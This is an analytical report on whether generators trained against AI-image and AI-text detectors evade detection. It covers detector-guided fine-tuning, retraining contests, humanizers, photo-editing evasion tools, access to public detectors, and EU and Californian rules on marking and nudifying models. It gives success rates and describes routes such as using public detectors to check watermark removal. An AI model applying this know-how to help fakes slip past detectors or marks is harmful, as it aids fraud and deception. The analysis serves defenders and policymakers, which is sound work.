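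Cao and colleagues also repeated the process, steering the generator against the improved detector and retraining the detector again. A second round raised the ResNet-50 detector's average by 1.3 points, and a third raised it by another 0.7. They conclude that the first round finds most of the important weaknesses. Drawing the same number of pictures from three generators instead of one helped about as much as adding rounds. The average reached 80.2% after one round with three generators, compared with 80.1% after three rounds with one generator.

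Different detectors also seemed to lead the generator to similar pictures. The hard examples found with three detectors overlapped heavily when plotted, and pooling them improved the retrained detector by only 0.7 points over using one detector's examples. A defender may therefore not need many detectors to find the main weak spots. The overlap also suggests that an evader who trains against one detector may make progress against others, although transfer was uneven in the studies of altered pictures. But the plot shows only differences that the ResNet-50 detector can register, so another detector might clearly separate pictures that overlap in the plot.

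The main limitation is that the seven collections are fixed. They measure how well a detector handles unfamiliar generators, not how well it handles an opponent who adapts to it. The later rounds did include such an opponent, in a sense, since the generator trained against each improved detector. But the reported results are accuracy on the collections, not the share of new pictures that got past the detector. Accuracy could have risen in every round even if the generator kept learning to evade each new detector.

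The text detector RADAR gives some idea of what to expect from retraining. It was trained against a paraphrasing model that was itself trained to evade it, and it held up best in Pedrotti and colleagues' experiments. But it still missed far more machine-generated articles once a language model had been trained to imitate human-written ones.

A detector with a balanced accuracy of 93.9% would also leave a platform with a lot of work. If its error rate were the same for fakes and photographs, the hypothetical platform from earlier would get about 9,400 correct flags and 60,000 wrong ones. A stricter threshold would reduce the wrong flags but let through more of the borderline pictures that an evasive generator produces.

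### Who moves faster

PROBE's search and retraining took 31 GPU-hours for the smaller detector and 58 for the larger one. Detector developers and the people trying to evade them can both train repeatedly at that scale, so computing power probably doesn't determine which side succeeds.

A defender's harder problem is finding examples. It needs the files its detector has passed as real, so it has to learn about them some other way, perhaps from user complaints, fact-checkers or a police investigation. A small actor may never post enough files to retrain on. A fraud that uses 200 pictures leaves far fewer examples than the 5,000 in PROBE's smallest test, and the defender may find only a handful of the 200.

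If the trainer publishes the modified generator, however, the defender can download it too and make unlimited labelled examples, as Chai and colleagues did. Detectors should therefore be easiest to retrain against models that many people share. A generator that its maker keeps private can escape notice for longer, but fewer people use it. This weakens the simplest version of the worry about many small actors, in which one skilled person equips thousands of others.

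How long evasion lasts depends on timing. Suppose the evader releases a new version every *T* days, and the defender needs *D* days to notice it, collect examples, retrain, check for false positives and install the new detector. If *D* is shorter than *T*, the evader's current version goes undetected for a fraction

*D* / *T*

of the time. With *D* at 30 days, that is a quarter of the time if a new version appears every 120 days, and all of the time if one appears every month. No published study seems to measure either number for a real platform. The evader also has to know when to release a new version. If the platform's detector is private, the only sign of a change may be that posts start to disappear.

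An evader can't change a picture that is already online, so a platform can scan it again with each new detector. A fake therefore has to evade later detectors as well as today's to stay undetected. Late detection can still be useful for an archive, a court case or a study of a past election, but it does little for a person who has already sent money to a fraudster.

Each rescan with a new detector will flag some genuine photographs that earlier detectors had passed, because the new detector makes different mistakes. It may also miss old fakes, since many have been compressed several times by the time a better detector arrives, and compression may have destroyed the traces it relies on. The new detector must also still detect output from every earlier generator that people continue to use or whose output they repost, so its training data keeps growing.

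The fifth premise therefore looks too strong as a claim about any one generator. Defenders who have examples of its output can usually expect to recover, although the evidence comes from laboratories. The premise is more plausible for small, private operations that do their harm before anyone notices them. Nobody appears to have tested how a long contest between retrained generators and retrained detectors would end.

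### Training generators to be easier to detect

A developer can use the same kind of training to make a generator's output more detectable. Saito, Koike and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized*, did this with language models. Their method, PUPPET, has a model write five answers to each prompt. A detector estimates how likely each answer is to be machine-written, and a separate program scores its quality. The combined score is

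*S* = ½ *z*(detectability) + ½ *z*(quality),

where *z* puts the two on a common scale by measuring how far each answer lies from the average of the five. The model then learns from pairs that contain the best and worst answers to each prompt, through direct preference optimization, which Pedrotti and colleagues had used for the opposite purpose.

The effect was largest on exam essays by Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 10.5% of the essays before the model was trained and 84.5% after. The essays also improved slightly, from 6.77 to 7.19 on a nine-point scale, as graded by another language model. When Saito and colleagues trained for detectability alone, quality fell, so the training needed to reward quality too.

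By comparison, a green-token watermark made 99% of the essays detectable at the same false-positive rate with almost no change in quality, but paraphrasing greatly weakened it. When a program reworded the texts, the AUC of the five watermarks in the study fell by as much as 49 points, while PUPPET's fell by 1.2. Saito and colleagues suspect that their model learned patterns of style and sentence structure that survive rewording, but they did not test this.

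The results at very strict thresholds are less certain. Saito and colleagues also report a detection rate of 75.5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but they tested on only 200 human essays. One wrong flag would be a rate of 0.5%, so the test can't distinguish 0.1% from somewhat higher rates.

PUPPET could help with detection, which otherwise gets harder as models improve. Across three sizes of Qwen3, another open-weight family, the detector's average AUC fell from 88.7% for the smallest model to 76.0% for the largest. After training, it was about 97% for both. Cost is no reason for a developer to refuse, since a training run takes one or two GPU-hours.

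The gains were largely specific to the detector used in training. Training the model with one detector lowered the average AUC of another, MAGE, by 0.7 points, whereas training with MAGE itself raised it by 1.0. Saito and colleagues present this as part of the design, comparing the detector to a watermark's secret key, which lets a developer trace its own model's output after release.

The comparison holds only if the developer keeps the detector secret, but Saito and colleagues' main detector is a public one from 2019. Anyone could download it and reverse the preference in the training pairs. They also didn't test whether the added detectability survives further fine-tuning, and there is no obvious reason a learned style would last longer than a text watermark. Like those watermarks, the added detectability mainly helps identify output from people who aren't trying to hide it.

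### What a public detector gives away

Retraining works better when evaders can't immediately study the new detector, but restricting access often also excludes the people who most need to check a file. A local newspaper, for example, can't ask a platform to run its private detector on a picture that arrived by email. Defenders can choose among several levels of access, each with a drawback.

| Access | What an evader can learn | Cost to others |
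|---|---|---|
| Open release of the weights | Everything, including the gradients | The detector may quickly lose its value |
| A yes-or-no answer | Whether a file passes, but not by how much | Users can't tell a borderline result from a confident one |
| A limit on queries | The same answers, more slowly | People with large collections have to wait |
| Vetted users only | Nothing directly, unless somebody shares an account | The public can't check files, and someone must decide who qualifies |
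| A private ensemble | Only what happens to posted files | Outsiders can't measure its errors, and combining detectors can add false positives |

Releasing a detector openly lets researchers test it for false positives and bias, and lets people check sensitive files without sending them to anyone.

Hiding the detector's score and returning only a yes-or-no answer slows training at first. Suppose a reinforcement-learning method compares pictures in groups of eight, and the detector flags 98% of pictures. It will flag all eight in 85% of groups (0.98⁸), which leaves the method no difference to learn from. Once half of the pictures pass, fewer than 1% of groups get the same answer for all eight. Hiding the score therefore protects a strong detector better than a weak one. It also withholds information that honest users need, particularly where fakes are rare and a large share of flags are wrong.

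Query limits slow down anyone who submits many files to a detector. With a limit of 100 files a day, an evader using one account would need 200 days to submit 20,000 pictures. The evader could open more accounts, but a service can monitor for that. The same limit would make a newsroom take 50 days to check an archive of 5,000 photographs, so services that set limits tend to exempt trusted users.

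Keeping a detector secret offers less protection if it is built on a public backbone. Secrecy also shields a bad detector from criticism, because a user whose genuine photograph is removed as synthetic has no way to show that the detector often makes the same mistake.

Current forensic tools fall at different points in the table. Many academic detectors are fully open, and Saito and colleagues ran six text detectors themselves. Companies sell access to others, and platforms screen posts with detectors that outsiders generally can't query. An evader can therefore already practise on many detectors, so restricting one more helps mainly if its weaknesses differ from those of the open ones.

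### Duties to provide detection tools

European and Californian rules now push developers to offer public detection, mostly for the marks they put in their own output. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) lets providers of generative AI systems voluntarily show that they comply with the AI Act. The underlying duty has applied since 2 December 2026 to systems on the market before August, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

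The Code requires each signatory to offer a free way to check whether its system made or altered a file. This can be a public specification, a program that people run themselves or an online service. It must be open to the general public if they may see the content. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if its tool is expensive to run. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups always get free access with no limit on volume.

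The Code lets providers restrict the detection of watermarks in ordinary text to verified experts, on the grounds that the results can mislead. Forensic detection is optional because the Code's drafters did not consider it mature enough to meet the AI Act's requirements. Providers that offer it may restrict it in the same way. Where feasible, providers must indicate whether a result rests on metadata, a watermark or forensic analysis.

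This arrangement withholds forensic classifiers, which an evader can train against most directly, from the general public. But it requires public detectors for image, audio and video watermarks, and someone who modifies an open model can use these detectors to check whether the watermark is gone. The Code therefore encourages rate limits, and it requires good security practice where uncontrolled access could compromise the watermarks.

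It also lets a provider replace its detection tool only with one that still recognizes content the provider marked earlier. A provider that closes its tool without a replacement must hand it to the authorities. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service, so that people don't have to try each company's tool in turn.

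The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) similarly began by requiring large providers to offer a free public detection tool for images, video and audio, but not for text. The tool had to accept uploads or links and let other software query it. A provider could impose "reasonable limitations on access" in response to demonstrable risks to the security or integrity of its generative system. It is unclear whether this exception covered someone who merely used the tool to check whether a mark had been removed.

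The legislature rewrote the Act soon after it took effect. SB 1000, which became law on 30 September 2026, removed the threshold of one million monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). In an analysis of the bill before it passed, the California Assembly called the required program a "disclosure verification tool" instead of an "AI detection tool".

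The new name describes the tool better. The tool has to recognize only media from the provider's own system, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* pointed out about the original version. People who get used to these tools may need reminding that a negative result doesn't show that a picture is genuine.

Privacy rules limit what providers can learn from their own tools. The Code of Practice requires them to delete each submitted file as soon as they have checked it, although they may keep minimal traffic records to prevent abuse. This protects a journalist who uploads a confidential picture, but it also means that a provider may notice thousands of queries from one account and have no files left to show that they were successive attempts to remove the same watermark.

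## Simpler ways that generated media escapes detection

The sixth premise is that training a generator against a detector gives people something they couldn't already get by easier means. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) calls this marginal risk, meaning the risk a technology adds compared with existing technologies, closed models or some other reference point.

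For detection, the comparison is simple to write down. Suppose somebody posts *N* fakes. A share *e*₀ would get past the detector by whatever means the person would otherwise use, and a share *e*₁ gets past with a specially trained generator. The training then adds

*N*(*e*₁ − *e*₀)

missed fakes. Since *e*₁ can't exceed 1, training can't add more than the detector would otherwise have caught. The ten classifiers tested on circulated pictures in WildAIGC-Bench caught only 28% of the fakes, so against them even perfect evasion would add at most 2,800 misses in 10,000. Against a detector that catches 90%, it could add 9,000.

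The marginal risk can be considerable even when an easy alternative exists. Kapoor and colleagues judged it low for open models that search software for security flaws, partly because defenders can use the same tools. But they judged it considerable for nonconsensual sexual images, even though people had long been able to make them with Photoshop. Anyone can fine-tune an open model on pictures of a particular person, and once that version is public, people with no skill can use it.

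### Ordinary image tools

In *WildFakeToolBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a non-expert could evade detectors using public advice on image processing. They gathered advice from 220 web sources and had a language model turn it into 156 small programs that run on an ordinary computer. Nobody adjusted the programs against a detector. They applied the programs to 105 pictures from five generators and ran the results through six detectors.

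Every detector was vulnerable to at least one tool. The best tool got 25% of the previously flagged pictures past the most resistant detector and 100% past the least resistant. But most tools did little, and the average success rate across the collection ranged from 3% to 23%, depending on the detector. One tool got 25% of pictures past one detector but only 4% past another.

Even these averages overstate how well the tools work. Li and colleagues tried five settings for each tool on each picture and counted a success if any of the five evaded the detector. Someone who can't see the detector's results has to choose one setting without knowing whether it will work. The altered pictures also only had to stay structurally similar to the originals, which doesn't guarantee that they still looked natural.

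With eight tools available, every detector missed at least one version of more than 80% of pictures. That figure applies only if someone can pick the right version from as many as 1,275 per picture, which makes it similar to the upper bounds in the study of 60 face detectors.

On the hypothetical platform from earlier, which misses 1,000 of 10,000 generated uploads, the average success rates would raise the misses to between 1,300 and 3,100. The average transfer rates in the 60-detector study gave 1,600 to 2,800. The comparison is rough because the detectors and pictures differed, but a photo-editing tool chosen blindly seems to work about as well as an alteration computed against a different detector.

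Even before any processing, the six detectors missed an average of about 26% of the 105 generated pictures. Individual detectors flagged between 48 and 101 of them.

### Evasion by accident

One way to get past a detector is to use a generator that is new to it. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty detectors on ten generators released between December 2022 and May 2026, some of them LoRA variants. The best detector available when each generator was released had an accuracy of 99.5% on the 2022 generators and 76% on the 2026 ones. Most of the other detectors did little better than guessing on the newest generators. The generators' developers were presumably trying to improve image quality rather than evade detection.

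Ordinary fine-tuning can have the same effect. Cao and colleagues found that most detectors performed worse on Realistic Vision, the photorealistic variant of Stable Diffusion 1.5, than on the original model, though no detector had trained on either. The researchers conclude that better visual quality can be enough to cause such a drop.

In *An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection* (2024), Abdullah, Cheruvu and colleagues found something similar when they tested eight detectors on 16 variants of Stable Diffusion made by internet users. Every detector got worse, and detection rates fell by as much as 54% on average across the variants. The way developers trained the detectors may partly explain the drop. Abdullah and colleagues point out that one leading detector's training data didn't control for the content and quality of the pictures, so the detector may have learned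 the wrong cues.

Accidental evasion is unreliable, though. When RealGen's developers fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on human preference scores, a held-out detector rated the model's images as slightly more likely to be fake. Someone who downloads a variant at random could end up with a generator that is easier to detect than the original.

But there are a great many variants to choose from. Abdullah and colleagues counted over 3,000 variants of Stable Diffusion in February 2024, which was one of the reasons for their study. That number now looks tiny:

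- Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, cite a study that identified over 100,000 variants on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. They themselves found almost 35,000 models made to depict identifiable people, with almost 15 million downloads. Making one can take as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.
- *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), which is about recognizing add-ons made for child sexual abuse material, draws on descriptions of 63,288 image LoRAs from a single platform.
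- *Customization under Fire* (2026) reports that Civitai trained 868,069 LoRAs a month. The figure comes from a case study by Runpod, a cloud-computing vendor, and many of those LoRAs may never have been shared.

These counts measure different things, so they don't give a growth rate, but they show that no detector developer can collect examples from every variant. If 1% of the 100,000 variants on Civitai happened to evade a given detector, the site would host 1,000 such models, although a user would still have to find out which ones.

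### Humanizers and the evidence of real use

Commercial services called humanizers already rewrite machine-written text so that detectors will classify it as human. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), one of them promises a refund if a detector flags its output and advertises more than 22 million users.

Independent tests of that service gave very different results. In the same study, two commercial detectors each missed more than 96% of its rewrites of academic abstracts. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tested 11 commercial humanizers against seven commercial detectors, and the same company's tool did worst. On average, the detectors gave its output a 13% probability of being human, compared with 96% for the most successful tool. The texts and most of the detectors differed, and the software may have changed between the tests, so neither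 result is a reliable guide to what a customer should expect. An older study, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), found one commercial detector robust to humanizers, while the performance of others depended on the case.

Humanizers also damage the text. Each of the 11 commercial tools changed or dropped a number, name or quoted phrase in at least 35% of the documents that contained one. A student might not notice, but wrong figures make a forged press release easier to expose.

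Wang, Zhu and Chen also tested a humanizer that anyone can download. With the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, four detectors caught only 5% to 20% of its rewrites of US government texts, but they had caught even fewer of the machine-written drafts, 4% to 8%. Their low detection rates therefore don't show that the humanizer helped the texts evade them, since each of the four did slightly better on the rewrites. Only the fifth detector, a general-purpose AI model, did worse, falling from 73% to 57%.

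It is hard to find out how commercial humanizers work. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools and found that some were language models with special instructions or some fine-tuning. Many were black boxes, so their success at evading detectors can't show whether a company trained its model on a detector's score. A tool may not need such training. In *China Science Daily*, Li Huiyu (2026) describes a new humanizer for academic papers that the head of the detection company Pangram called uncomplicated. In early tests, Pangram's detector caught most but not all of the humanizer's text.

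Three employees of Pangram, which sells detectors, wrote *DAMAGE*, so their judgments aren't disinterested. They trained a language model against their own detector's predictions and report that the detector remained fairly robust.

The documented cases of detector-guided training come from people who were testing detectors, improving pictures or entering a competition. None of the evidence above shows a criminal, a propagandist or a commercial humanizer training a generator this way. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because anyone who did it for fraud would have good reason to keep it secret.

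*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a broad survey of harmful image models, identified 23,947 models advertised for harmful purposes on eight hosting sites, counting different versions and copies separately. Its ten categories of harm come from the sites' rules. They include political misinformation and "spam and deception", but not evasion of detectors, so the survey wasn't designed to count evasive models.

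It does show how such a model could spread. About 41% of the models had copies on other sites, and 12% were still accessible after the original site banned them. One group of developers had completed 914 paid commissions. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) also reports that most of the paid requests on Civitai are for LoRAs. Someone who can't train an evasive add-on might therefore be able to buy one, if anyone offered it.

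### What training adds at each premise

Detector-guided training costs tens or hundreds of dollars per run and requires a detector to train against, whereas a photo-editing tool or another person's fine-tuned model is often free. A casual user who wants to get one picture onto a platform therefore has little reason to train a model this way.

The size of RealGen's gain depends on which generator it is compared with. RealGen raised the average "real" score from Effort, its held-out detector, by about 17 points over the original FLUX.1-dev. But SRPO, a related generator that other researchers had tuned for realism and human preference, already scored about 10 points higher than the original, so RealGen's gain over SRPO is only about 7 points. Training does have the advantage that, unlike photo-editing tools, it needn't degrade the picture, and RealGen's pictures were no worse by the usual measures.

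Photo-editing tools and alterations computed against a single detector both worked well on some detectors and badly on others. Abdullah and colleagues also altered a generator with the help of a stand-in detector, and all eight of their detectors did significantly worse on its output, although some were much more resilient than others. Training a generator can therefore help its output evade detectors that the trainer never queried, but other methods can too.

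For watermarks and provenance metadata, the added risk is close to zero as long as good generators that use neither are available.

Training could help an attacker most at the fifth premise, the defenders' response. Defenders can train a detector on the output of popular variants and public editing tools, but they will have few examples from a generator that somebody keeps private. Such a generator may also get around newer kinds of defense. Hashmi and colleagues propose certifying a photograph as authentic only if no known generator can reproduce it closely, with the threshold set so that at most 1% of generated pictures receive a certificate. Their guarantee assumes that the attacker has limited computing power and can't fine-tune a generator. That assumption is optimistic when a fine-tuning run costs $50 to $250, though nobody seems to have tested whether a fine-tuned generator would defeat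 the method. The method also certifies few genuine photographs, less than 3% of 3,000 pictures from Reddit when tested against generators from 2024.

The best argument for taking the technique seriously is its convenience. A trained generator's output evades detectors by default and at scale, and anyone who downloads the small LoRA file can use it without knowing anything about detectors. Kapoor and colleagues describe fine-tuned models changing the production of sexual images in the same way.

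The simpler alternatives are convenient too, which weakens the argument for detector-guided training. A short program can process thousands of pictures automatically and is even easier to share than a fine-tuned model. An ordinary photorealistic fine-tune may happen to evade detectors with no extra step, and people already share such models as LoRAs. Detector-guided training deliberately produces a result that others get by luck. This is more useful to someone who has a particular detector to beat and expects to keep posting for months than to someone with one fake to post.

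The added risk could also grow as detectors improve. Suppose simple methods now get 30% of fakes past a detector and a trained generator gets 50% past, a difference of 20 points. If a better detector cuts the first figure to 5% and leaves the second at 50%, the difference grows to 45 points, even though fewer fakes get through overall.

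## Legal duties of people who modify and host open models

Concern about small actors has led to calls for regulation to cover people who modify released models. Some laws already cover them, at least on paper. Most of these laws deal with marking generated content or with particular harmful uses, and hardly any address generators trained to fool forensic classifiers.

Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes an open image generator and uploads the LoRA add-on to a model-hosting site. A stranger downloads it, combines it with the original generator and posts the pictures it makes on social media. The generator's developer, the hobbyist, the hosting site, the stranger and the social media platform could each have legal duties, depending on the country and the add-on's purpose.

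### Who has to mark the pictures in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has separate rules for providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. If the system generates media, the provider must ensure that the output carries a machine-readable mark and is detectable as AI-generated. A deployer uses a system under its own authority and must disclose deepfakes and some published text. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking output.

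The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply these rules to modified systems. In one example, a company modifies another provider's generative system, for instance with new training data, and puts the result into service under its own name. The company then becomes the provider of a new system, even if it offers the system for free. The example sets no minimum size for the modification.

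A hobbyist who uploads only a file of LoRA weights probably has no duty to mark anything under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, because the article applies to systems. The European Commission exempts people who release free and open-source components, including models, that don't amount to a system. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains that a model becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. A LoRA file is even less complete than a model, because it does nothing without the generator it was trained for.

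A hobbyist who sets up a web page where visitors type a prompt and receive a picture becomes the provider of an AI system. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to Article 50, and its exemption for personal, non-professional activity covers only deployers, so neither removes the hobbyist's duties under that article. The hobbyist may rely on a mark that the original developer built in, but remains responsible for whether it works. If fine-tuning has erased that mark from the weights, the hobbyist has to add another.

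Under the final guidelines, individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media don't have to label them. The May 2026 draft was stricter. According to Conventus Law, its exemption would not have covered someone who shared a deepfake of a local mayor to criticize the mayor's policies. Someone who regularly earns money from the pictures they make counts as a professional and must label any deepfakes. Laws against fraud and defamation apply to everyone.

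It is unclear who has to mark the pictures when a private person makes them at home by combining one developer's model, somebody else's interface and a hobbyist's add-on. Each supplier can say that they provided only a component. A company that combined the components into a working system for its own use would count as a provider, but it is doubtful whether the same reasoning applies to a private person. If it doesn't, nobody in the chain has a duty to mark the pictures.

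Social media platforms aren't deployers under the AI Act when they only carry other people's content. The European Commission "strongly encourages" them to preserve marks and help users detect generated content, but it can't fine them under the Act for failing to. A site that only stores weight files seems to be in a similar position. If it also lets visitors generate pictures on its own servers, as some hosting sites do, it is running a generative system and has to mark the output. The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires hosts to deal with notices about illegal content.

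National market surveillance authorities enforce most of this, and anyone can complain to them. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that lawmakers have extended the Office's role to systems and models from the same corporate group, and to systems embedded in very large platforms. A national authority would oversee a hobbyist's web page built on another developer's model.

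The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a business, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Small businesses face the lower of the two figures, so a two-person company with a turnover of €200,000 can be fined at most €6,000. A private individual has no turnover to limit the fine, so the €15 million maximum formally applies, though authorities must keep fines proportionate. Authorities will probably find it harder to identify the person than to set the amount. Article 50 applies to providers outside the EU if they offer their systems there, but an EU authority has little power over an anonymous account on an American hosting site.

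### The one-third test for modified models

The AI Act has a second set of rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. These rules have their own test for people who modify a model, and it is easily confused with the test for AI systems.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes a provider of one only in exceptional cases, when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that this threshold is a rule of thumb for whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

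Small fine-tunes come nowhere near a third. The model card for Stable Diffusion 1.4 puts the original training at 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 processors. Cao and colleagues' run on that generator took about 25 hours on A800s, which compute at the same speed. The ratio is

25 / 150,000 = 1 / 6,000.

A modifier would have to use 50,000 GPU-hours to reach the threshold, at a cost of $100,000 to $500,000 if a GPU-hour costs $2 to $10. (Stable Diffusion 1.4 may itself be too small to count as general-purpose, but the comparison would be more lopsided for a bigger generator.)

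If the modifier can't find out how much computation the original model took, the fallback threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. An A800 performs at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 25 hours come to at most 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/1,200 of the lower threshold.

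Lowering the threshold would do little to improve detection, though critics could call it far too high, since a $50 run can affect the detection of every picture the model later produces. Modifiers above the threshold only have to meet the model rules for their own changes, mainly by documenting what they changed and what new data they used. They don't have to mark any output, because Article 50 doesn't apply to models. A laboratory that spends half a million dollars retraining a model and releases only the weights therefore has no marking duty, while a hobbyist who runs a popular web generator on a slightly fine-tuned model does.

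### What the Code of Practice asks of open models

According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is an adequate way to show compliance with Article 50. Providers who don't sign the Code have to show compliance another way. The Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's and expect more requests for information.

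Signatories of the Code generally have to mark images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Signatories must keep the keys that sign this metadata confidential except where the setting makes this impossible, and the Code gives local deployment as an example. If a key ships with downloadable software, anyone who looks for it can find it and sign whatever they like.

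The first draft of the Code urged developers of open-weight models to put marks in the weights. The final text only encourages model developers to watermark at the model level, so that companies building on their models can comply more easily. It also defines "model watermarking" as adding the watermark while the system is generating content, a step that other software can leave out. The Code therefore doesn't oblige anyone to release weights that mark their own output. Such an obligation might have had little effect anyway, because these marks have survived further training poorly.

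The rules on removing marks are also lighter for open models. Signatories must normally prohibit users, in their terms of use or documentation, from deliberately removing or tampering with metadata. For systems and models under open-source licences, they need only tell users in the documentation that leaving the metadata alone is good practice. A developer who had signed the Code would meet this requirement by including that advice in the documentation, even if the hobbyist never read it.

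Signatories also promise not to supply or promote tools whose purpose is to circumvent machine-readable marks. An add-on trained to strip a watermark would be such a tool, and a hosting site that signed the Code would presumably have to refuse it. The promise doesn't bind the hobbyist, who hasn't signed the Code. It also doesn't cover an add-on trained to fool a forensic classifier, because that add-on leaves any mark in place.

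The same gap exists throughout Article 50. The technical solutions must withstand "adversarial attacks" where feasible, but these solutions are only the provider's own marks and the means of reading them. If the hobbyist's web page adds a reliable watermark and signed metadata to every picture, it complies, even if the hobbyist trained the generator to evade every existing forensic classifier. In practice, few people who wanted to deceive anyone would use such a page, because the marks would identify the pictures as AI-generated.

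### Europe's ban on systems for sexual abuse imagery

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two prohibitions to the AI Act. They cover AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit imagery of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026), and neither depends on the provider's size.

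A provider breaks the ban by releasing a system intended to produce such material. A provider also breaks it by releasing a system that lacks reasonable safeguards if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require "significant technical modification". A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so accidental output doesn't break it.

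The original developer's responsibility depends on what counts as a significant technical modification, which the regulation doesn't define. If loading or training an add-on that depicts a particular person counts as significant, the developer of the original generator isn't responsible for what the add-on makes possible. If that change is too easy to make to count as significant, developers of open generators have to anticipate it, and they have few ways of doing so. The European Union lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, prompt filters, output filters and abuse detection. Only the first two are built into the weights that people download, and further training can weaken refusals. The recitals do allow authorities to consider open-source release when they judge what a provider should do after somebody reports misuse.

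The hobbyist's legal position again depends on whether they share a system or a component. A web page that undresses people in photographs is plainly a banned system. A LoRA file made for the same purpose is a component, so a court would have to decide whether uploading it amounts to placing an AI system on the market. A literal reading would exclude the file and leave a large gap in the ban, because people usually share this capability as add-ons.

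Someone who makes such images at home for private reasons may also fall outside the AI Act's ban on use, because the ban applies only to deployers and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. That person would then be subject to criminal law instead. The Act expressly leaves criminal prosecution open, and the threat of prosecution is probably most of what deters private individuals.

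Campaigners have had mixed reactions to the EU ban on nudifying AI. The 5Rights Foundation's *5Rights’ Coalition help secure EU ban on nudifying AI but gaps remain* welcomed the ban, which its coalition had demanded. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, counts the prohibitions among its concerns about the law.

Even with these gaps, detector evasion weakens a ban of this kind less than it weakens a marking rule. A woman who finds her face on a sexual image knows that it is fake, even if a detector classifies it as real. The authorities can act on her complaint without proving statistically that a generator made the picture. It also does not matter whether the generator was fine-tuned for $50, bought from a stranger or run by a large company. For synthetic images of child abuse, there may be no victim to complain, so police and hosting sites depend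 more on finding the material themselves.

Under the narrow research exemption, developers may test whether their own systems can produce child abuse material only where national law gives them a "without right" defence, which covers people with a lawful reason to handle such material. The legal risks for researchers who study harmful add-ons therefore vary by member state.

### California and the federal takedown law

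California's AI Transparency Act puts the main duty on developers. Under the California Business and Professions Code, they must include a latent disclosure in generated images, video and audio. This hidden information gives the provider's name, the system's version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. It must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. Developers must also give users the option of a visible label (Mayer Brown, 2025). The legislature postponed these duties to 2 August 2026 to match the EU's timetable, according to the National Law Review.

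As originally written, the Act also covers systems that a developer licenses to others. The developer must require by contract that the licensee keep the system's ability to add the latent disclosure. If the developer learns that a licensee has disabled it, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

This works reasonably well between two companies that know each other, but badly for open releases. The hobbyist accepted a standard licence by downloading a file, the developer doesn't know who the hobbyist is, and some common open-source licences are irrevocable. Even when a licence can be revoked, revoking it doesn't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

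SB 1000 removed the Act's original threshold of a million monthly users, which no ordinary hobbyist would have reached, so a small web generator is no longer exempt solely because of its size.

A 2025 amendment, the California Legislature's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, adds a duty for hosts. From 1 January 2027, a hosting platform must not "knowingly make available" a generative system that doesn't place the required disclosures. A hosting platform is a website or application from which Californians can download a system's source code or weights, whether free or paid, and the site in the hobbyist's case fits that definition. SB 1000 has since rewritten parts of the Act, so the version that takes effect may differ from the 2025 wording.

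Read strictly, the 2025 rule would stop hosts from offering almost any ordinary open image model, because the software around the weights usually adds the disclosure, not the weights themselves. A looser reading would let a host offer weights that come with software able to add the disclosure, but anyone who downloaded the weights could run them with other software. The word "knowingly" protects a host that hasn't examined a file, which gives hosts a reason not to look. The amendment also leaves open whether an add-on that is useless by itself counts as a "GenAI system."

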